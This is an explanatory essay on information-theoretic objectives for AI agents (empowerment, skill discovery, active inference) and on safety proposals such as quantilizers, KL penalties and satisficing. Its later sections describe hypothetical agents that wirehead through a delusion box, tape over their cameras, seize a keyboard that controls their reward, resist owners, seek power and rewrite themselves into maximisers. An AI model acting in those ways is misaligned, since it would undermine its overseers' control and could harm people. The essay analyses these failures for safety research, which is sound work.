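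The agent can also read the cue or wait. Before its first reading, the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, so the agent controls only whether it opens a door, reads or waits, and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Knowledge of the prize's location raises empowerment only by giving the agent more control over whether it finds the prize. Empowerment is log₂(2^0.531 + 1 + 1) = 1.78 bits after one reading, and would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the agent knew the location for certain.

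The agent uses the probabilities p(a) that achieve the maximum only to score a situation, and does not choose its actions according to them. It calculates how much empowerment each possible next move would leave it with, then chooses the move that leaves it with the most. If the two-door agent has to stay at any door it opens, opening a door leaves it with 0 bits. So it keeps reading the cue, becomes more and more certain where the prize is, and never collects it. If it can change doors, it immediately opens one without reading the cue, because either result reveals the layout and leaves it with 2 bits. In both cases, it would behave the same way if the prize and the shock swapped places.

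In one of the simpler tests that Salge and colleagues review, an agent in a maze of 10 × 10 squares can step in four directions or stand still. Its empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares), so it moves towards the well-connected squares. In another test, with a box in an open grid, the best place to stand depended on the agent's sensors. An agent that could push and see the box was most empowered next to it, while one that could push but not see it was equally empowered everywhere. This matters for safety because an agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for effects it can't perceive, so a dish robot with no microphone ignores the noise it makes.

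The number of steps also matters. With 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach every square from every other, so all squares would have the same empowerment and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

Maximising empowerment works well when the task is to avoid getting stuck. An agent that does this can balance a pole, and it has a reason to avoid its own destruction, which would leave it with 0 bits of empowerment. But as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, it will not seek out a goal state in which it has few options. Gathering options for oneself also looks a lot like seeking power, and some researchers have a machine maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own.

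A variant called *realised* empowerment measures the mutual information under the actions the agent actually takes, so the agent must use its options as well as keep them. At the junction, an agent maximising it visits all eight rooms equally often. A robot that always goes to the kitchen because the dishes are there scores 0, since its action never varies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that pursuing a goal tends to make behaviour deterministic, whereas maximising this kind of information requires randomness.

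### A skill label and the states it leads to

In *skill discovery*, the agent learns distinguishable behaviours before it has a task. It draws a random label z, say a number from 1 to 4, and follows a policy that depends on z. A second network, the discriminator, receives the states the agent visits and predicts the label. The agent's reward is log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives the true label in state s and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. If the discriminator does no better than chance, it gives the true label a probability of 0.25 and the reward is 0. If it gives the true label 0.9, the reward is 1.85 bits. As both networks train, the four behaviours become more distinct, until the discriminator can easily tell them apart.

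Variational Intrinsic Control (2016) maximises the mutual information between the label and the final state, and also adjusts how often the agent draws each label. Diversity Is All You Need (2018) trains the discriminator to predict the label from individual states along the way.

The labels have no meaning, so the mutual information would stay the same if the agent swapped the behaviours attached to labels 1 and 3. That is harmless while the labels are the agent's own, but not if they stand for things a person wants. The objective also doesn't measure whether a behaviour is useful or how far apart two behaviours are. Stopping at two points a centimetre apart counts as much as stopping at opposite ends of the house, if the discriminator can distinguish the points. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, METRA, a 2024 method, abandoned mutual information for this kind of reason.

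*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that maximising mutual information does not prepare an agent for every task, however many skills it learns. The paper describes each policy by the fraction of time it spends in each state (with later times discounted), and rewrites the mutual information as the average KL divergence between each skill's distribution and the average distribution over all skills. To maximise it, the agent keeps only the policies furthest from that average, all of them equally far away.

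Suppose a robot can mix three routines:

| Routine | Kitchen | Bedroom | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

An agent that uses A and B equally often spends 45% of its time in the kitchen, 45% in the bedroom and 10% in the hall. A and B are each 0.9 bits from that average, while C is only 0.06 bits away, so the agent drops C. But if its owner later rewards time in the hall, C is the best of the three.

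Every skill the agent learns is optimal for some reward that depends on the state, but the agent misses many other policies that are too. Under a mild regularity condition, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, while the number of policies that are each optimal for some reward can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 skills, compared with up to 1,048,576 policies. Many environments have far fewer such policies than this maximum, but adding more labels doesn't close the gap, because past a certain point the agent only learns duplicates.

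Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average over the learned skills is the best place to start adapting to an unknown reward, judged by the worst case and counting both the reward lost and the KL divergence from the starting distribution. In the example, no routine is more than 0.9 bits from the average of A and B, and any other starting point would be further from at least one routine. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. Real agents adjust the weights of a network and have to explore to find out what the adjustment did, so Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning idealised. The result supports using skills as a starting point for training more strongly than it supports picking the best skill without training further.

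### Internal representations and inputs

An agent that receives camera images has to compress them into an internal representation. If it maximises the mutual information between that representation and the images it has already received, the representation keeps as much information about the images as it can. This affects what the agent notices and remembers, but does not directly affect how it acts.

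Maximising mutual information doesn't make the representation useful. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order loses no information, so a scrambled picture scores as well as a tidy list of objects. When space is short, the objective favours whatever varies most. Suppose the dish robot can store only one yes-or-no fact. It is sunny outside the window half the time, so storing whether it is sunny is worth 1 bit. The dishes are clean 90% of the time, so storing whether they are clean is worth only 0.469 bits, and the robot stores the weather instead.

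Once the objective covers future inputs, it affects the agent's behaviour. The agent seeks the observations from which it will learn most about whatever its representation describes, such as the state of a room or the rules of its environment. This is information gain, with the same strengths and weaknesses as in active inference. If the agent would learn equally much from both, it is as curious about the pattern on the wallpaper as about whether the cat is in the dishwasher.

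### Estimating the information

Mutual information is easy to calculate in examples with two doors. In a realistic environment, the agent has to estimate it.

The *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm* finds empowerment exactly in small problems. Suppose a robot arm can leave a cup on the table, which always works, or try to grab it, which fails half the time and leaves the cup on the table. The algorithm first gives each action a probability of 0.5, so the cup ends up on the table 75% of the time. It then calculates the KL divergence from each action's outcomes to these average outcomes, which is 0.415 bits for leaving the cup and 0.208 for grabbing it. Their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for these probabilities. Next, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its divergence in nats and rescales, which gives 0.536 and 0.464 and raises the mutual information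 to 0.317 bits. Repeating these steps brings the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Both actions then have a divergence of 0.322 bits, which is the arm's empowerment.

The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) begins by assuming that these probabilities are known. Errors in the agent's model cause errors in the empowerment it calculates. The number of sequences also grows exponentially with their length, as it does when an active inference agent scores every plan. For continuous outcomes, the sums become integrals, which the agent has to approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judges that this takes too much computation for a robot to do while it operates.

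The *Barber-Agakov bound* replaces the exact probabilities with a learned decoder, a network that sees the outcome and guesses the action. If q(a|s′) is the probability the decoder gives to the action actually taken, then

mutual information ≥ H(a) + E[log₂ q(a|s′)].

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence from the true distribution over actions to the decoder's distribution. In the two-door example with a 90% reliable choice, a decoder that assigns 0.9 to the more likely door gives the exact mutual information, 0.531 bits. An underconfident decoder that assigns 0.7 gives 0.363 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.323 bits. The discriminator in skill discovery is also a decoder, but it predicts the label instead of the action.

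The bound errs on the low side, so an agent can undervalue an unfamiliar room where it has plenty of control if its decoder hasn't yet learned what its actions do there. The bound is also of little use to an agent that is supposed to hide its goal, because a low value may mean either that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the goal or that the decoder is bad at guessing it.

*Contrastive* estimates, like the contrastive models that pick out a matching image, turn the problem into a multiple-choice test. The best known is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Take an action and the outcome that followed it, and mix in outcomes that followed other actions, so that there are K candidates altogether. A network scores how well each candidate fits the action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The estimate is

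log₂ K + E[log₂ (probability given to the true outcome)].

A probability is at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With 8 candidates, it is at most 3 bits, even if the true mutual information is 20 bits. Reaching 20 bits would take at least 1,048,576 candidates. For an agent trained on 8 candidates, the estimate would differ little between a junction with a hundred exits and one with a thousand.

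### One divergence for many objectives

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner et al., 2020) derives all these objectives, and expected reward, from a single formula. The agent minimises KL[p ‖ τ], where p is the actual distribution of everything in the system, which the agent can partly influence, and τ is a target distribution. Different choices of variables and target give different objectives.

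To get empowerment, let x be the agent's future inputs and a its future actions. The target is τ(x)τ(a|x), where τ(x) says which inputs are preferable and τ(a|x) is a decoder that guesses the actions from the inputs. The actual distribution is p(a)p(x|a). The divergence is the average log of the actual distribution minus the log of the target:

KL[p ‖ τ] = E[ln p(a) + ln p(x|a) − ln τ(x) − ln τ(a|x)].

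Grouping the terms for inputs and the terms for actions gives

KL[p ‖ τ] = E[KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)]] − E[ln τ(a|x) − ln p(a)].

The last term is the Barber-Agakov bound on the mutual information between actions and inputs, so the divergence contains realised empowerment with a minus sign. Other choices work in a similar way:

| Variables besides the inputs | What the target contains | Resulting objective |
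|---|---|---|
| None | Exponentiated reward, times the inputs the agent's own behaviour produces | Expected reward |
| Actions | Exponentiated reward, the environment's actual behaviour, and a fixed distribution over actions | Expected reward plus randomness of actions |
| Actions | A decoder from inputs to actions | Empowerment |
| Skill labels | A decoder from inputs to labels | Skill discovery |
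| Representations or model parameters | A model that explains the inputs | Representation learning for past inputs, information gain for future ones |

An agent that minimises the whole divergence won't necessarily seek empowerment, even though the derivation shows that empowerment is one part of it. Suppose τ(x) gives eight colours of light equal probability. One machine has eight buttons that each produce a different colour, and another has eight that all produce a random colour. An agent that presses the buttons at random has 3 bits of empowerment with the first machine and none with the second. But each button's outcome on the first machine is also 3 bits away from the even spread in τ(x), which exactly cancels the empowerment, so the divergence is 0 for both machines. With a perfect decoder, the whole expression reduces to KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)], which is the same whether variety comes from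 control or from noise. The free energy of the expected future had the same flaw, since its value was as good for the broken cue as for the working one.

Expressing expected reward as a KL divergence also requires a target that depends on the agent's behaviour. Minimising a KL divergence normally favours varied inputs. Hafner and colleagues remove that effect by multiplying the exponentiated reward by p(x), the input distribution that the agent's own behaviour produces. The ln p(x) terms then cancel, leaving −E[r(x)]. The target has to stay unnormalised because its normalising constant would change with the policy. Since the target changes whenever the agent's behaviour does, it hardly describes what the world should be like. De Vries and colleagues used a similar device when they chose priors that depended on the result of inference.

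Hafner and colleagues accept that the KL divergence can describe any system that has reached a steady state, since we can choose the system's actual distribution as the target. Their paper also contains no experiments. The framework is therefore better for classifying objectives than for predicting behaviour or recommending an objective. The classification is useful because it makes a designer specify the target and which variables the information connects, and the agent's behaviour depends on these choices.

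### Putting other objectives into active inference

A designer can change an active inference agent's objective while keeping the way it forms beliefs and selects actions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates the framework's inference and action selection from the score it gives to plans, and shows how other *intrinsic motivations*, objectives that need no external reward, can replace expected free energy. For example, the two-door agent could keep its probability tables, belief-updating method and softmax, but rank its plans by empowerment.

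Kiefer considers information gain and empowerment closely related objectives, and cites a claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. He argues that if preferences play no part, minimising expected free energy maximises the information between states and observations, and that the agent chooses its states by acting. This is reasonable when the agent's actions determine the hidden state. But the two objectives differ for the two-door agent, which can't move the prize. Once it knows where the prize is, it can't learn anything more by opening a door, so its information gain is 0, while its empowerment is at its maximum of 2 bits.

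## Does dropping the reward remove reward hacking and power-seeking?

An agent without a reward function has no reward to hack in the literal sense. But it still uses its sensors and its model of the world to score how well it meets its objective, so it may find a way to score well without doing what its designer wanted. It may also seek power, either because power helps it achieve its objective or because the objective is itself a measure of power.

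### Tampering with the sensors

In the 1950s, Olds and Milner found that rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of looking for food. The equivalent in AI is *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies it as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes feedback tampering, in which the agent instead influences how its reward function is trained or updated.

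Other objectives have their own version of the problem. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite whatever reaches its sensors. They ask how four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use it:

- A reward maximiser sets its reward signal to the maximum. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
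- An agent with a goal defined by observations fabricates those observations.
- An agent that tries to predict its inputs feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids relying on the box, because its own fabrications teach it nothing.

Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments, not as rigorous theorems.

An active inference agent with preferences over observations resembles the second of these agents. Suppose the two-door agent can tape a picture of the prize over its camera. It would then be certain to see the prize, which scores 0.511 nats. Opening the door that the cue indicates scores 0.595, so the agent prefers the tape even to that. The ambiguity term doesn't discourage this, because it penalises noise and the picture never changes.

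Preferences over hidden states are safer, since an agent that understands the tape knows that the tape doesn't move the prize. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* similarly recommends defining the agent's goal on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer. That argument is less convincing for an agent that learns its model, because the designer still has to find the part of the model that represents the prize. A state that actually means "the camera shows the prize" predicts just as well as the correct one until somebody tapes over the camera.

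### Information that matters to nobody

Curiosity gives an agent some resistance to the delusion box, but empowerment attracts the agent to it, because empowerment measures how much the agent can influence its own sensors. An agent that can use the box to show its camera any of 1,024 pictures has 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 3 bits at a junction that leads to eight rooms.

A skill-discovery agent can also score well without doing anything useful, for instance by holding one finger in a different position for each skill label. In both cases the mutual information is real, but it is between variables that nobody cares about.

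The agent can also exploit errors in its estimates. The Barber-Agakov bound is guaranteed not to overestimate only if the average is over what actually happens, but an agent that plans ahead averages over what its model predicts. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that a lift will stop at whichever of eight floors the agent selects, when the lift really stops at random. The agent calculates that the lift gives it 3 bits of control, when it gives none, and heads for the lift. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose control it overestimates. Trying the lift would correct this error, but discovering some errors that way would do too much harm.

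### Preferences that drift

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) notes that an active inference agent can learn its preferences from data. This could help the agent adapt when a person changes their mind, but it also lets bad experience lower the agent's standards.

Suppose the robot that carries trays of glasses starts with a preference of 0.8 for an intact tray, stored as counts of 8 intact and 2 dropped. It adds every new tray to the counts. On a slippery floor it drops 10 of the next 20 trays, which makes the counts 18 and 12 and lowers the preference to 0.6, so the robot's goal has changed without any tampering. When the floor dries, the robot can match its new preference by hurrying and dropping two trays in five, which keeps the preference at 0.6.

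Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics in which the designer gives a robot a preference for low harm to people, and the robot learns its other preferences to serve that one. A fixed preference about harm would limit the drift. But they also allow the robot to learn this preference over time, so it could drift too. The proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet developed agents that can carry it out.

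### The dark room

The *dark-room problem*, a long-standing objection to the free energy principle, is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the limited appeal of such a room shows that perception and action do more than reduce surprise.

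*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A football fan who finds the ground empty on match day is surprised, even though there is little to see. Similarly, an animal that expects a stimulating environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while a cave-dwelling species stays.

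In active inference, prior preferences encode these expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that expected free energy therefore "elegantly solves" the problem, because people don't expect to spend long in the dark, although bats might. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) adds that a dark room provides no precise information, so the ambiguity term should keep agents out of it.

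The argument from ambiguity works only if darkness makes observations noisy. If everything looks equally black, the observation is perfectly predictable and its ambiguity is zero, as it was when the two-door agent waited. Information gain can still give the agent a reason to leave the dark room, but only until it has nothing left to learn. After that, and sometimes before, its behaviour depends on its preferences. If the designer swaps the preferred probabilities of the prize and the blank, waiting gets a lower score (0.511) than reading the cue (1.672), so the agent always waits, which is its equivalent of staying in the dark room.

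Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the reply makes the principle true by definition, because any behaviour is unsurprising under some model. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to the tautology in natural selection. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticises another reply, that agents leave dark rooms because they optimistically expect something better outside. An agent that sought out dark rooms would also be going where it expected to be, so optimism doesn't explain why other agents leave.

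Evolution has given animals preferences that keep most of them out of dark rooms, but an AI agent's designer has to supply those preferences. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), setting an agent's preferences equal to its own predictions brings back the dark-room problem. The paper proposes adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions it expects to improve its model.

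An agent that minimises surprise by sitting in a dark room is harmless. A more capable agent might make the rest of the world as predictable as the room, which could harm people and animals because their behaviour is hard to predict.

### Power as a means

An agent that has taken over its own sensors has a reason to protect that control. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can also rewrite the agent's code. They argue that the reward maximiser, which now gets the maximum reward from the delusion box, behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. For the agent with the taped camera, an owner who wants to remove the tape could be a threat.

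This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, are useful for most final goals. One could go further and treat minimising expected free energy as a formal description of instrumental convergence. An agent that wants preferred, predictable observations throughout its future will do better if it survives, improves its model, plans further ahead and controls its surroundings. It might even come to value being a free-energy minimiser above any aligned preferences its designer gave it.

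The argument is plausible for an agent that plans far ahead and can't get what it prefers without more control. But minimising expected free energy doesn't always lead to power-seeking. The agent that prefers a blank minimises it just by waiting. The claim about aligned preferences also assumes that the agent has a preference about what kind of agent it is, and the formula doesn't include one.

Tarsney (2025) gives a more careful analysis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the available lotteries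 in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so these results often give no prediction. Tarsney thinks they are more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents surrounded by strong rivals. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. His definition of power also doesn't require one agent to gain it at another's expense.

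His results don't fully carry over to active inference. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an agent that prefers some outcomes to others can always gain when its set of available lotteries expands in every direction. But the robot that drops one tray in five already has a risk of zero, so taking over the kitchen can't lower it. The risk term therefore gives an agent no reason to seek more power if it can already match its preferences.

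That difference from reward maximisation is real but easily lost. A designer who doesn't want broken glasses has to concentrate the robot's preferences on keeping them intact. If those preferences give an intact tray a probability of 0.999999, the robot can benefit from almost any increase in control. More control can also benefit the robot if its preferences cover many years, because it then has to guard against future interference.

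### Power as an end

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power by definition, because empowerment is the agent's control over what happens next, which is close to what Tarsney calls power. A robot with this objective wants the keys to every room, including those that a robot trying only to reach the kitchen would not need. A person who can lock a door directly threatens the objective, because a locked door limits what the robot can do.

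Such an agent may pursue power even when power wouldn't help with most other goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can be a convergent instrumental goal without further assumptions about how agents get their utilities. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

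An agent that values nine outcomes equally and the tenth not at all prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. An agent that maximises empowerment always prefers the veto, which gives it 0.152 bits instead of 0.133, whether or not any outcome is worth avoiding.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the broader claim that an ideally intelligent agent maximises empowerment even if its designer only asked for reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computation, so Self-AIXI approximates it by predicting its own behaviour instead of planning exhaustively. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the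 relation

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the optimal policy lies from the agent's prediction of its own actions. The divergence falls to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent ends up maximising its empowerment.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment, and reducing the divergence only makes the estimate more accurate. Correcting the underconfident decoder in the two-door example likewise raised the estimate but gave the agent no more control. A robot with only one possible action could predict itself perfectly and would still have no empowerment.

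Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger argument about agents that value control directly. If two regions offer the same short-term reward but one allows more possible actions, a reward maximiser may be indifferent between them, while an agent that seeks empowerment chooses the region with more control. They warn that similar concerns apply to an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity. However, they treat curiosity and empowerment as nearly the same drive, and the two differed for the two-door agent. Their paper is theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power.

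### Is caution built in?

According to Da Costa and colleagues, minimising expected free energy promotes cautious behaviour. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes that are improbable under its preferences, and the ambiguity term makes it gather information to assess the risk properly. Their example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions before starting a task.

The agent avoids an outcome only if its preferences cover it. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) explains that, in its framework, having no preference over a variable amounts to liking whatever the agent predicts will happen. A dish robot with no preference about the cat therefore won't be cautious about it.

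Flat preferences, which make all values of a variable equally probable, can be worse than no preferences. In their First Law example, Da Costa and colleagues suggest adding other variables with flat preferences, and expect this to leave the robot's actions largely unchanged. But if the robot has a flat preference over whether a glass is intact or broken, its risk is zero if it breaks half the glasses and 0.693 nats if it breaks none, so the preference gives it a reason to break glasses.

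Even when the preferences do cover a disaster, the agent may accept a substantial chance of it in return for information. Suppose a designer makes a disaster a million times less probable in the preferences than an ordinary outcome. The agent then scores the disaster ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats worse. The cue in the two-door problem provides 0.368 nats of information, so the agent would accept up to a 2.7% chance of the disaster to get it. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the designer would have to make the disaster about e^368,000 times less probable than an ordinary outcome. The small probabilities people usually write down are far larger than this requires.

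Da Costa and colleagues note that an agent in a new environment at first acts mainly to reduce ambiguity. It therefore explores most when it knows least about the dangers. Exploring may be harmless if the agent can ask a person, but it may run an experiment instead if it expects to learn more that way.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that doesn't know whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on the number that someone types into a computer. An ordinary Bayesian reward maximiser could benefit from seizing control of the keyboard to find out, an experiment that could be especially dangerous. An information bonus would give it a further reason to try, because the result would distinguish the two hypotheses. The paper instead proposes a pessimistic agent, which judges each action by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible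 model predicts. If this agent finds it plausible enough that only satisfying the operators counts, it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard and doesn't try.

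## Can an agent be made safer by limiting how hard it optimises?

Even the pessimistic agent takes whichever action it scores highest. Other designs keep an ordinary, flawed score but stop the agent from maximising it. The hope is that such a score still ranks ordinary actions fairly well, and is least reliable when an agent searches every possible action for the highest-scoring one.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

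Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. Its designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it maximises over everything the person might conceivably do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls this agent a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

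Suppose the dish robot's score is how quickly it empties the dishwasher, and one time in a million a person would tip the whole rack into the cupboard. A maximiser always tips the rack, because nothing is faster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the fastest 1% of people's attempts, so it tips the rack one time in ten thousand, which is 100 times as often as a person would.

To derive the general bound, write D(a) for an action's base probability and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q and the rest have Q(a) = 0. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So Q(a) never exceeds D(a)/q. If h(a) is any harm that the score leaves out, and h(a) is never negative, then

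Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause, and the designer doesn't need to know h. A rule that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break this guarantee if all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, so no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

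A simpler method is almost as good. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggests drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best one. With N = 100, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This cap also applies to good ideas, so if a person would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, the agent adopts it at most once in ten million.

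### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that making the agent more selective seems to improve its performance while raising the risk, until it fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This is more reassuring if the base distribution describes household chores than if it describes the work of AI engineers, some of whom build maximisers.

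The bound also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the score plus an unknown remainder that may be positive or negative. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 10 and half has a hidden harm of 10, so the remainder averages zero. If the top 1% by score all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer causes the hidden harm of 10 every time. Carey proves that quantilizing still gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit, though the guarantee weakens as that limit rises. Without such a limit, the best guarantee comes from pure imitation or, in some cases where hidden harm is limited, from maximising.

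Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent that maximised the score fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximiser on true performance in all three tasks.

Quantilizers did worse against plain imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. The 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A shortage of data may partly explain the weaker results, since the top 1% of 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38, and the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about 4.

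Most tasks take many actions, and the bound weakens if the agent quantilizes each one separately. Each step can multiply an action's probability by 1/q, so T steps can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)^T. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. A person would cause it one time in a million. If each of the three actions has the highest score at its step, a 0.01-quantilizer always takes all three.

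Quantilizing over whole plans restores the bound but leaves little room for improvement. Using q = 0.01 for a 100-step plan is equivalent, if spread evenly, to discarding only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids scoring every plan, for a version of quantilization that treats the costs of different steps as independent.

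Taylor had already shown that such assumptions can be dangerous. In one example, a trading program buys or sells a single share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the sequence as software. Each trade is ordinary, but together they could encode a hostile AI. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

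### A softer limit for language models

Developers of language models have often used a different limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from a reward that reflects people's ratings of its answers. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

E[r(x)] − β KL[π ‖ base].

Here π(x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer x, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

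−β E[ln π(x) − ln(base(x) × exp(r(x)/β))].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence from π to the distribution

π*(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π* itself.

Suppose the original model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the curt answer has a reward of 0 and the helpful one a reward of 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 and 0.74 (0.1 × e²), so the fully trained model gives the helpful answer 45% of the time, whereas a pure maximiser would always give it. This kind of training therefore already matches a target distribution, as active inference does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that this training is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward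 as the evidence.

A KL penalty with coefficient β limits the average change in log probability, while a quantilizer limits how much any action's probability can rise. This matters for rare disasters. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence from its base distribution of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and if a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base, the quantilizer keeps it to at most one in ten thousand, however high the disaster scores. If a language model trained with the KL penalty starts with the same one-in-a-million chance, and the disaster's reward is 13.33β higher than that of every other answer, all of which score equally, the optimal policy chooses the disaster 38% of the time, also with a divergence of 4.6 nats. With a gap of 20β, it does so 99.8% of the time. Training may stop well short of the optimum, but then the protection comes from stopping early rather than from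 the penalty.

### Accepting anything good enough

*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 term, means searching until one finds an option that is good enough. An AI agent could satisfice by accepting any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and the threshold is nine, it could accept an action with a 90% chance of making ten.

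In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong objected that a satisficer that can rewrite itself could meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. If the task needs a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is simple for the agent, becoming a maximiser may also be the easiest way to succeed.

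One reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. An agent on a game show has a target of 9 paperclips and tosses a coin. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse them, so it expects 9. Another reader replied that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance can plan to refuse without rewriting itself, though in this game it then behaves exactly as a maximiser would.

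Armstrong's argument shows that the threshold permits a satisficer to become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's. An agent whose current plan meets the threshold has no need to change. A more serious problem is that many actions may meet the threshold, including disastrous ones, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of them the agent takes.

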